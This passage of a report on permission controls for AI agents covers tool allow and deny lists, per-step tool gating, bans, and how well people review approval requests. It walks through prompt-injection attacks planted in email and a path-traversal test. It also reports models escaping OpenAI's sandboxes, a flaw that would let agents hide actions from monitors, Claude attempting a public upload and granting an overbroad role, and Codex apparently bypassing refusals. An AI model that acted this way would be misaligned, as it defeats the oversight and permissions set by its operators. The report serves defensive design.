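    - "send_mail"
    - "read_files"
    - "write_files"
```

Five tools are not on the "enabled" list: delete files, fetch web pages, run shell commands, pay invoices and manage user accounts. The model receives no description of them, and the host rejects any call to them. "Fetch web pages" is off because the assistant reads mail, and if it could do both, it could follow planted instructions to send private data out.

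Suppose the host checks "deny" first, then "allow", then "ask". The assistant can then open the March sales figures without asking, must ask before opening a contract in another folder, and cannot open the payroll. Under Yan's order, the same rules would make it ask about the sales figures too, because the general "ask" rule for reading files also matches. Operators should test a few calls after writing their rules. One test should use a path such as "/office/sales/../payroll/may.xlsx", which begins like a sales file but leads to the payroll. If the host compares only the text of the path, the "allow" rule could match it.

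Splitting a tool can make it easier to decide what to enable. *Agentao* (2026), which presents software for running agents under a host's policies, separates a tool that drafts a reply from one that sends it. Only sending affects the outside world, so an operator could enable the drafting tool from the first day and leave the sending tool disabled or require approval to use it.

### When to switch a tool on

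An operator can enable tools at installation, for a project, for a single task, or at the moment the agent needs them. Later decisions can fit the work more closely, but the operator has to make more of them.

Enabling tools at installation takes the least attention. The office assistant's operator makes twelve decisions once, but tends to grant too much because they don't yet know what the work will require. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that helped a financial firm check its customers' identities. The firm gave the agent broad access at the start because the firm's access system couldn't tie a credential to a single task. An audit found no misuse, but the agent could use tools that no individual case required, and the access review contained no justification for them.

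Enabling tools by project lets the same model have different powers in different places. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that can only read a database in one deployment but can write to it in another. It also proposes checking whether the set of tools lacks one the task requires or includes one the task doesn't need.

Enabling tools by task is narrower still. In Microsoft's agent, any user can add an "allow" rule that lasts for one conversation, so an engineer dealing with a fault, for example, can skip approvals. The rule can remove an approval prompt but cannot override an administrator's "deny". If the office assistant's 200 daily calls came from 20 tasks, enabling by task would require 20 decisions a day.

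An agent that requests permissions only when it needs them can wait until it knows what the job requires. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding agent repairing a failing build. It first asks for permission to read the code, requests write access six minutes later once it has found the fault, and gives up both after another six minutes. If it had asked for everything at the start, it would have held write access for 20 minutes. These figures come from a simulation with invented settings, so they illustrate the idea but don't show that real agents would behave this way.

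A mixture would suit the office assistant. The mail and calendar tools can stay on from installation, file access can be turned on project by project, and "pay invoices" can be on only for the monthly payment run, as long as someone or something switches it off afterwards.

### Narrowing the list at each step

Software can also make the choice, by working out before each step which tools the agent should have. The most detailed test comes from Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, who call their method risk-aware causal gating. Each tool has a record of what it needs before it can run, what it produces, how risky it is, and what authorisation it requires. Before every step, the software searches for the cheapest route from the current situation to the goal. The score of a route is

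number of steps + λ × total risk,

where a low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator chooses λ, which sets how strongly the software avoids risk. At the recommended value of 2, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software prefers a safe route of four steps, which scores 4. It then shows the model only the next tool on the route and withholds a risky tool until its authorisation is in place. If no trusted step can supply the authorisation, the software stops and asks for help.

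Suppose an agent is asked to answer a colleague's email about the budget. The software first gives it a tool for searching mail, then one for reading the message, then one for drafting a reply. It provides the tool for sending only after it has confirmed the recipient. If the email contains a planted instruction to forward the thread to a stranger, the agent has no tool for sending when it reads the instruction.

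Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 invented tasks with a registry of 100 tools. They wrote three planted instructions for each of 80 of those tasks, which made 240 attacks. The agent in the main test was a simple program that followed every planted instruction if the necessary tool was visible to it. It completed all the harmless tasks with each of the lists below.

| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible at each step, on average | Attacks that succeeded |
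|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Every tool able to run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% |
| Only tools needed next | 0.20 | 25% |
| Only tools needed next, with authorisation | 0.18 | 0% |

Choosing tools by relevance did not help at all. It hid about nine-tenths of the risky tools, but an attacker needs only one, and keyword matching kept the one the attack required. The setting of λ also mattered. At 0.5, the software withheld necessary tools and failed half of the tasks that called for a risky action.

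The paper repeats the comparison between the last two lists with seven commercial and open models. All seven made the risky call in exactly 25% of attacks with the first list and in none with the second. These uniform results suggest that the test measured the filter and hardly depended on the models.

The method also guarantees less than the zero suggests. It requires accurate records for every tool, a host that rejects calls to unlisted tools, and authorisation that planted text cannot forge. In the tests, reading an email could be enough to confirm the recipient, because the software trusted the message's sender data. Once the sending tool is available, the method does not check what the agent sends. An office assistant that answers mail all day would often have that tool available while a stranger's text is still in its input, so it would need a separate rule on recipients and attachments.

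AgenTRIM, from Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), also restricts the tools an agent can see at each step. It treats both too many and too few permissions as faults. This is sensible, because a filter that hid every tool would pass any safety test.

Parkinson and colleagues propose an elastic scheme that leaves more of the choice to the agent. The owner sets a small baseline of access that the agent always has and a limit that it cannot exceed. Between the two, the agent can borrow access for a limited time, for example 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Borrowing uses a budget that refills slowly, and access returns to the baseline when the time or the budget runs out. The agent sees how much of the budget each tool would use before it chooses, and it can save budget by returning access early.

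In their simulated attack, a planted instruction makes the agent request one private code repository after another. The agent obtains eight before the budget runs out, and a fixed limit on combined access stops it from publishing any of them. The budget and the limit hold even if the agent ignores the prices. It is not yet known whether the prices would make an agent choose narrower tools. The results from Yang and colleagues give some reason to doubt it, because a written instruction to prefer such tools became less effective as errors accumulated.

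### Will operators simply enable everything?

Opt-in visibility depends on operators using the list properly. They might switch on every tool to avoid interruptions, or never discover the one they need. Experience with older systems supports the first worry. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they required. Neither concerns AI agents, but the people who configure agents are also tempted to grant access once and not revisit it. Uppala's low rates of explicit refusal support the second worry.

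Bundles reduce the number of decisions. OpenClaw offers ready-made profiles such as "coding" and "messaging", and the office assistant could have one bundle for correspondence and another for the monthly payment run. However, a bundle is only as safe as its most powerful tool, and it may include tools that its name doesn't suggest. OpenClaw's coding and messaging profiles also allow the tools of any MCP servers the operator has configured, so someone who picks "messaging" and has connected an accounting server may have enabled payments as well. The host should therefore show the full contents of a bundle before the operator accepts it.

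Safe defaults limit an agent even when its operator never opens the tool list. Pimcore's starting set lets an agent read files within its own folders and do little else. A read-only default would protect less with an assistant that reads mail, because a mailbox contains both private data and strangers' text. Docker warns that the author of a downloaded agent may have set the agent to run every tool without asking, and Docker lets the user's own setting override the author's.

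The remedy for the second worry is to let the agent ask for a tool by name. The host could give the model a short list of tools that are off but available on request. If someone asks the office assistant to pay a bill, the assistant could then reply that it needs "pay invoices" and ask the operator to enable that tool for the task. Parkinson and colleagues add that a refusal should include the reason and any less powerful alternative. They also want the host to write the explanation from its own records, because a planted instruction could control the agent's account of why it needs the tool.

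Requests of this kind would make people less tempted to enable everything in advance, since a missing tool would lead to one question instead of a failed task. But an attacker could use planted text to make the agent request more power, so the list should leave out tools whose misuse would be hard to repair. For the office assistant, the list could include "pay invoices" and "fetch web pages", but it should leave out "manage user accounts" and "run shell commands", which may be better banned permanently.

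## Forbidding whole classes of action

Someone who is tired, hurried or deceived can still switch on a tool that is off by default. A broad prohibition removes that option, but it also blocks any useful actions in the same class.

### What a ban does well

An operator only has to think about a ban when writing it, but an "ask" rule needs someone's attention at every request for as long as the assistant runs.

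Repeated requests do not weaken an enforced ban, because the host refuses every one. Suppose instead that a person reviews each request and catches forged invoices 90% of the time, independently. An attacker who gets ten forgeries to the assistant then has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of having at least one approved. The real figure could be higher, because people read less carefully as requests repeat, or lower, if the first forgery puts the reviewer on guard.

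Bans are also easy to audit. An auditor can have the assistant attempt a payment, confirm that the host refuses it, and search the log for payments that went through. Auditing approvals is harder, since the auditor has to reconstruct what the person saw each time and decide whether approving was reasonable.

The other advantage is time. An operator can ban something before understanding it, which is how several employers responded to OpenClaw.

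### Employers' bans on OpenClaw

OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and became popular in January 2026. On 26 January, Jason Grad, chief executive of the internet proxy company Massive, told his 20 employees to keep it off company hardware and away from work accounts. According to extracts from a press report on the discussion site SoylentNews, he did this before any of them had installed it, under a policy of "mitigate first, investigate second". Massive then tested OpenClaw on isolated cloud machines. By mid-February the company had released a product that lets OpenClaw agents browse the web through its services, but it still kept the agent off its own systems unless protections were in place.

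Valere, a software company, also banned OpenClaw at first. Its chief executive, Guy Pistone, feared that the agent could use a developer's computer to reach the firm's cloud services and its clients' credit card details, and that it was good at erasing traces of what it had done. He later let a research team try it on an old computer, as Multiplayer.it's *Meta e aziende IA proibiscono OpenClaw ai dipendenti* reports. Neither company lost much by banning the agent first, because its staff did not yet depend on it.

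Reports of a ban at Meta are less clear. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists Meta among the companies that banned OpenClaw over security flaws and unpredictable behaviour, and Multiplayer.it attributes the ban to a spokesperson. The original report, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, says one executive warned his staff that they could be fired for using OpenClaw on the laptops they normally work on.

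In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, while other notices only required prior approval. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Several organisations told staff to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. Meanwhile, Tencent and JD.com were rolling out OpenClaw apps, and agencies in cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering subsidies to companies that built on it.

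A ban on a named product can quickly go out of date. OpenClaw had already been called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and Chinese companies released their own versions. The head of one large software company told reporters he saw no need for a special ban, because corporate devices allow only about 15 programs and should block everything else. A list of allowed programs blocks a new agent under any name, but only on devices the company controls.

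### OpenAI's pause on tool use

A broad ban can interrupt work that depends on tools, as OpenAI's restrictions on its own models did in 2026. In July, models in an internal OpenAI test escaped their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running any job in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. It later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each job before letting it resume.

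Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of jobs were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI prioritized moving safety research into the secured environments. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI says the stricter standards caused significant costs and delays. Wider monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covered.

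Those measures did not prevent another escape in September, when a model in training that should have had no internet access used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI responded by halting training, evaluation and inference with tool use, "defined broadly", for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the halt lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

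During the pause, OpenAI had agents attack its own barriers. It had kept a few connections open for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, which gave them limited internet access. Some agents also escaped the virtual machines meant to contain them. OpenAI fixed the faults and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit without its monitors noticing.

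Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a fault that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

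A narrower ban replaced the pause. OpenAI's models can again use browsers and run code during training, but they work in what the company calls an "offline world" of stored web pages and cannot reach the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company intends to keep this ban until better safeguards justify wider access, but does not explain what those safeguards would be. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes these research settings from customers' use of released models, since a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

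Storing pages is useful for smaller operators too. If the office assistant is not allowed to fetch web pages, someone could save the product and delivery pages of the firm's regular suppliers for it to read. The assistant could then answer most questions about delivery terms, but it would miss any changes made after the pages were saved.

### What a ban costs

Counting tool calls understates how much work a ban prevents. Of the office assistant's 200 daily calls, 10 send something out or cannot be undone, so banning that class would block 5% of its calls. If the 200 calls come from 20 tasks and the 10 blocked calls belong to different tasks, the ban stops half the tasks before they are finished. Sending the drafted replies by hand takes at least as much attention as reading ten approval requests, so the ban saves attention only if the person leaves those tasks unfinished.

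People may also get around a ban by using their own tools. Sergey (2026) argues this in *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, on the website of Adversa AI, a security vendor. He compares OpenClaw with ChatGPT, which some firms banned while their employees kept trying to use it, directly or through other services. ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a short summary of a news article, describes employees connecting personal agents to company systems, often without IT approval. Both are weak evidence of how common the practice is, because neither gives a measurement and a security vendor has an interest in the problem looking large.

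An employee could get around a ban by linking a personal agent to a work account through a consent screen, a password saved in the agent's browser or an access token. The agent then has the employee's access rights. If the firm forbids its office assistant to read mail and an employee connects a personal agent to the same mailbox, the firm still faces the risk it was trying to avoid and no longer controls the agent's settings. An employer can make this less likely by offering an approved agent with narrower access, or by letting people apply for an exception, as some of the Chinese notices did.

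Strict controls can also push people to turn off all protection at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Gusto, one of its customers, found that constant approval requests were pushing engineers towards that mode. The available figures concern approval requests, not bans, but a developer whose legitimate command runs into a ban would have a similar reason to bypass the checks. An administrator should therefore be able to lift one ban without removing the others.

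### Narrow bans that no approval overrides

An operator can avoid most of the lost work by permanently banning a small set of actions and leaving the agent fairly free to do the rest. Claude Code does this in its auto mode, where a model reviews the agent's tool calls and allows or blocks them in place of a person. Anthropic designed this reviewer never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", even if the user asks for them. One such category is sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and an organisation can add its own.

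These bans depend on where the data is going. Before Claude Code uploads code, the reviewer checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, so the agent can save work to the team's private repository but not to a public one. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do. A ban on all uploads would also have prevented the leak, but it would have blocked uploads to the internal drive too.

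The "never" rule is not absolute, because a user can leave auto mode or run the command personally. The reviewer is also a model that can only block leaks it recognises, and Anthropic acknowledges that it does not eliminate risk.

Conventional software can apply a ban more predictably. In ConLeash, a permission system built by Li and colleagues, the user writes a rule in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". ConLeash translates this into a formal rule and checks every tool call against it. A call that breaks the rule fails even if the user has chosen "always allow" for that tool. ConLeash also tracks data as it changes form, so if the agent compresses a confidential file and tries to email the archive, the archive inherits the file's label and the rule still applies.

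This kind of ban depends on translating the rule and describing each call correctly. In 50 real agent sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had authorised. That test covered permission limits in general, but failing to detect a forbidden call would also let it past a ban.

The office assistant's settings file already denies access to the payroll folder, and because the host checks "deny" rules first, no "allow" rule can override that. But these rules match only the file path. If someone copies the payroll into the sales folder, the assistant can read it there and, with one approval, email it out. Preventing this would require a rule that applies to the payroll data wherever it is stored.

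### What practitioners say they would never grant

Many people who work with agents already have such limits in mind. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| What the agent would get | Share who would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
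| Root access, which gives full control of the computer | 56.1% |
| Permission to delete | 23.4% |

Deletion ranks lower among forbidden actions than its dangers might suggest. More people, 69.2%, said they were less likely to allow it than other actions, which leaves room for exceptions. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. They rely on backups and version history to recover from mistakes.

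The answers also reflect the work these people do. A coding agent seldom needs email, so denying it access has little effect on its work, whereas an office assistant without email would be nearly useless. Some interviewees also would not let an agent do anything in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. GitHub's coding agent has a narrower limit, which lets it upload changes to a separate branch but not directly to the default one.

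The survey recorded the stated views of volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media, who chose from a fixed list of answers. People may act differently under pressure. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start without permission checks, which suggests that they do, though some of these sessions may run in isolated environments, where 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant access.

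### When another tool can do the forbidden thing

Banning a tool does not necessarily prevent the result the operator fears. If the office assistant may not use "delete files" but can run shell commands, it can still delete files. It could also use "write files" to erase a document's contents, although the firm could restore the old version. An assistant that may not pay invoices could email the accountant to ask for a payment, and the accountant might assume that the manager had approved it.

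Rules that block particular shell commands have the same weakness, because many commands can produce the same effect. Anthropic treats permission to run any Python program as practically equivalent to permission to run any command. In auto mode, Claude Code therefore ignores "allow" rules that broad and sends the commands they would have approved to its reviewer. In June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written at least one "allow" rule for shell commands, and such broad rules were common.

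One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues suspected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, of working around refusals. After the user refused several requests, the agent eventually stopped asking and carried on, and the user could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits. Denying a single call expresses only a narrow rule, such as "you are not allowed to read my passwords file". The researchers want tools that let people distinguish this from a ban on any action that requires the password.

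The operator can enforce the wider rule at a point that every route must pass through. If the agent's bank login has no right to make payments, neither the payment tool nor the shell can make them. A sandbox that leaves out the payroll folder protects it from every program running inside. Such barriers need testing. When OpenAI searched for ways onto the internet, the weaknesses were in supporting services that the company had deliberately left connected.

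### Choosing between a ban, a switch and a question

An operator can choose a treatment for most tools by working through four questions in order.

1. Does the agent's work need this action? If not, leave the tool off. If misuse could also do lasting harm, ban it so that nobody can enable it in a hurry.
2. If the work needs it, can the operator undo a mistake? If so, enable the tool within a limited scope and let it run without asking. A disclosure of private data counts as something the operator cannot undo.
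3. If a mistake would be permanent, can the person answering judge the request from what the host shows? If so, enable the tool but ask each time. If not, ban it for the agent and have a person do the work.
4. Can the host enforce the ban against every other tool that is switched on? If not, close the other routes before relying on it.

For three of the office assistant's tools, the answers lead to different treatments.

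| Tool | Needed? | Can the operator undo it? | Can the operator judge a request? | Can the firm enforce a ban? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoices | Monthly | Rarely | Yes, if the request shows the order and the bank details | Yes, through the bank login | Enable for the payment run and ask each time |
| Delete files | Occasionally | No, because there is no recycle bin | For one named file, but not for hundreds | Yes, if the shell stays off and the file login cannot delete | Ban until there is a recycle bin |
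| Manage user accounts | A few times a year | Only in part | Seldom | Yes, through a login without administrator rights | Ban |

For payments, the operator can combine an approval request with a narrow ban. If the bank login can pay only accounts that a person has registered, a forged invoice with new bank details fails even when the operator approves it by mistake. The approval request is then mainly a check for wrong amounts and duplicate bills.

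Whether to forbid deletion depends on how the firm stores its files. If it had a recycle bin that kept deleted files for a month, the operator could undo most mistakes and might let the assistant delete freely within the sales folder. Until the firm has one, the assistant can list files that appear out of date, and a person can delete them.

Account management is the hardest of the three to judge from an approval request, because a role's name may not show everything the role allows. In another of Anthropic's internal incidents, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. The automated reviewer noticed the mismatch, but an office manager looking at the role's name might not have. If agents are banned from managing accounts, someone has to add or remove them by hand when an employee joins or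 leaves, which takes a small office a few minutes several times a year.

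## How many approval requests a person can judge

An "ask" rule depends on the person who answers it. Research on older security warnings found that people often miss the content of a request, and miss more of it as requests repeat.

### Earlier warnings and permission screens

Microsoft's Windows Vista showed a prompt whenever a program tried to change the system, and paused the program until the user approved. Fathi reported in *User Account Control* that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after the first major update. In a Microsoft lab study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) studied 45 users of Vista and its successor, Windows 7, and found that 69% did not use the approval system correctly.

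Before releasing Windows 7, Microsoft showed half of a test group every UAC prompt and the other half a reduced set. DeVaan reports in *Update on UAC* that people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. Users who got every prompt were nearly four times as likely to see more than two, yet malware reached both groups' computers at about the same rate. The extra prompts may therefore have added little protection, although DeVaan gives neither the size of the groups nor the infection rates.

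Android phones asked users to approve an app's permissions only once, when they installed it. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users in 2011 and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list of permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% did not know that the permissions existed, and only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what specific permissions allowed. Repetition can't fully explain this inattention, because people who have never noticed a screen have not grown tired of reading it. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when the permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

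Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, can begin almost immediately. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* quotes a brain-imaging study in which activity in the visual areas fell dramatically after the second exposure to a warning. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues found that participants' attention to warnings declined over a five-day working week and recovered only partly overnight. In a separate three-week experiment on people's own phones, users heeded app permission warnings less and less.

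The same paper reviews earlier experiments. In one, only 14% of people immediately noticed that the contents of a familiar dialog had changed. In another, the share of people who noticed a change fell to about a third when they saw the dialog more often. A study of browser warnings found that people remembered how they had answered an earlier warning and gave the same answer to a new one, even when the risk was different.

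Vance and colleagues object that many laboratory experiments showed people far more warnings in a short session than they would see in normal use. That objection applies less to AI agents, which can send dozens of requests in an afternoon.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest direct test with an AI agent in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would use an automated reviewer by default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

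Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer had allowed. The other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
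| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the 89.0% the reviewer stopped alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the reviewer missed, so they were no better at finding its mistakes than at finding dangerous commands in general.

Testers also did worse as requests accumulated. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The reviewer's rate did not change with the length of the session.

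The drop from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall result. If testers did no better than 17% at any stage, an overall rate of 13.6% means that at most about 28% of them, or some 300 people, met the dangerous command after 50 requests. That is still a reasonable sample, but a bigger problem is that Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. People who approve everything by reflex get through requests quickly, so those who reached their fiftieth request may have been less careful from the start. Habituation would produce the same pattern, and the earlier research makes it a likely cause, but it may not account for the whole drop.

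The setting could have biased the results in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than a developer working on a real project. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. A real mistake, such as a deletion aimed at the wrong folder, may look much more like ordinary work. An office manager might do better than 13.6% when checking a familiar supplier's invoice and worse when checking a shell command.

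Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because fewer interruptions make its product more attractive. The results show how many dangerous commands each side stopped but not how many safe ones, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so this small sample favours human judgement. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the reviewer was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The 1,053 testers' answers show how people typically respond to requests, but a careful person with few requests could do much better.

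Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. The developers had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But even though the developers were working on their own code, more harm got through with manual approval.

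### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. The earlier post gave the figure as 93%. Fathi had the same worry about Vista's 89% approval rate. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users click by reflex, though many probably do.

Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect judge would refuse that one and approve the other 999, for an approval rate of 99.9%. Someone who approved every call without looking would have a rate of 100%, only 0.1 percentage points higher.

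The calculation is similar when people also refuse some safe requests. Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous requests the person catches, and f the share of safe requests the person refuses anyway. Then

approval rate = 1 − [d × c + (1 − d) × f].

With d at 0.001 and f at 3%, a person who catches every dangerous call approves 96.9% of requests, and a person who catches none approves 97.0%. The approval rate therefore depends mostly on how often people turn down harmless requests, perhaps because the command was clumsy or they had changed their minds. We can't tell from the 97% figure whether those users were good at spotting dangerous calls.

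The experiment with planted commands is more useful than years of approval logs because the vendor knew which request was dangerous and could count how many people refused it. An operator with only the office assistant's approval log cannot tell whether 200 calls approved in a row were all safe or whether the person approving them stopped reading at the tenth.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

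Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and concludes that people examine plans more closely. That may be right, but the base-rate problem applies here too. A plan can be wrong in many ordinary ways, while most single commands are routine, so someone who examined both equally closely would still reject more plans.

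Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they interrupt their coding agents, and the developers' reasons fit this explanation.

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had asked for | 51% |
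| It was about to change files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

A plan can reveal the first two problems, and sometimes the third, before any work begins. It is also easier to judge than a shell command, because the user knows what they wanted and can read in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. With a shell command, the user has to work out what it would do and whether the task needs it, often while thinking about something else.

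Rejecting a plan usually leads to a better one, so it is a normal way of steering the work, whereas rejecting a command may only delay a job the person wants finished. One plan can also cover dozens of commands, so people have fewer plans to read and less opportunity to get used to approving them.

The 39% is not evidence that people would notice a dangerous step in a plan, because nobody planted one. A sound plan can also lead to unsafe commands. The office assistant might propose to "archive last year's contracts", and the operator would sensibly approve. The assistant might then delete the originals before checking that the copies had saved, which the operator could not have caught from the plan.

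### What developers report about their own approvals

Of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. But respondents could choose several descriptions of their habits, and 33.6% said they skim requests, 31.8% that they check the named file, and 20.6% that they approve by default. Separately, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think this last figure is probably too low because it is self-reported.

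In the interviews, practitioners gave reasons for the decline. One found that careful reading defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped after seeing many similar requests. A third approves without much thought when rushing to deliver. Only the second case is habituation in the strict sense. The other two practitioners knew they should read the requests but decided, or felt forced, to spend the time elsewhere.

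In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, a request that stands out is more likely to get a careful review than the averages suggest. But the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment should have stood out, and 86% of testers approved them. The two studies had different participants, so the gap doesn't prove that practitioners overrate themselves, but it does mean that operators shouldn't treat people's own reports of how carefully they read requests as a measurement.

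Salerno and colleagues also conclude that software learning from its user's past decisions should not assume that someone who has clicked "allow" fifty times wants it to allow the fifty-first call automatically. The user may have been tired or short of time.

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers to compare how the same person reviews the code an agent writes and approves the actions it takes. They recruited participants in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and a paid research platform. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks, self-declared bots and a large group of suspiciously fast answers. The developers rated how often they approved each of seven kinds of action without close review.

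Almost two-thirds (64%) often did so for at least one kind. The share for any single kind was lower, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. The 36% figure is a concern for an assistant like the one in the office example, whose most serious calls send something out through a connected tool.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve actions without close review in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands and reading secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check,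 but people who read diffs may also be more careful in general.

Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. It seems unlikely that learning about incidents made people careless. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also face more requests, which the survey did not count. The survey also collected all its data at one time, so it can't show whether the awareness or the habit came first.

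Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. The 65 developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than the rest for six of the seven kinds of action. The most common safeguard in the whole sample, used by 63%, was to require approval or a warning before risky actions, so many developers were relying on a check that they often did not carry out.

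These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be sensible. The survey also did not cover which actions people had already allowed in their settings, so two developers who gave the same answer may have faced very different requests. Wu and colleagues leave future studies to test whether scrutiny falls as requests accumulate within a session. Anthropic's figures of 17% and 5% are so far the best evidence that it does fall.

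### Catch rates for the office assistant

Those two figures allow a rough estimate of what approval requests would achieve for the office assistant. The calculation assumes that:

- the operator catches 17% of dangerous calls among the first 50 requests of the day and 5% after that;
- the operator's attention returns to its starting level each morning;
- when the assistant asks about every call, dangerous calls are spread evenly through the day.

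If the assistant asks about all 200 calls, the average catch rate is

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%.

If the agent asks only about the 10 calls that send something out or cannot be undone, the operator never reaches the fiftieth request. The catch rate is then 17%, provided that those 10 include every dangerous call. The operator would catch about twice as many dangerous calls while answering a twentieth as many requests.

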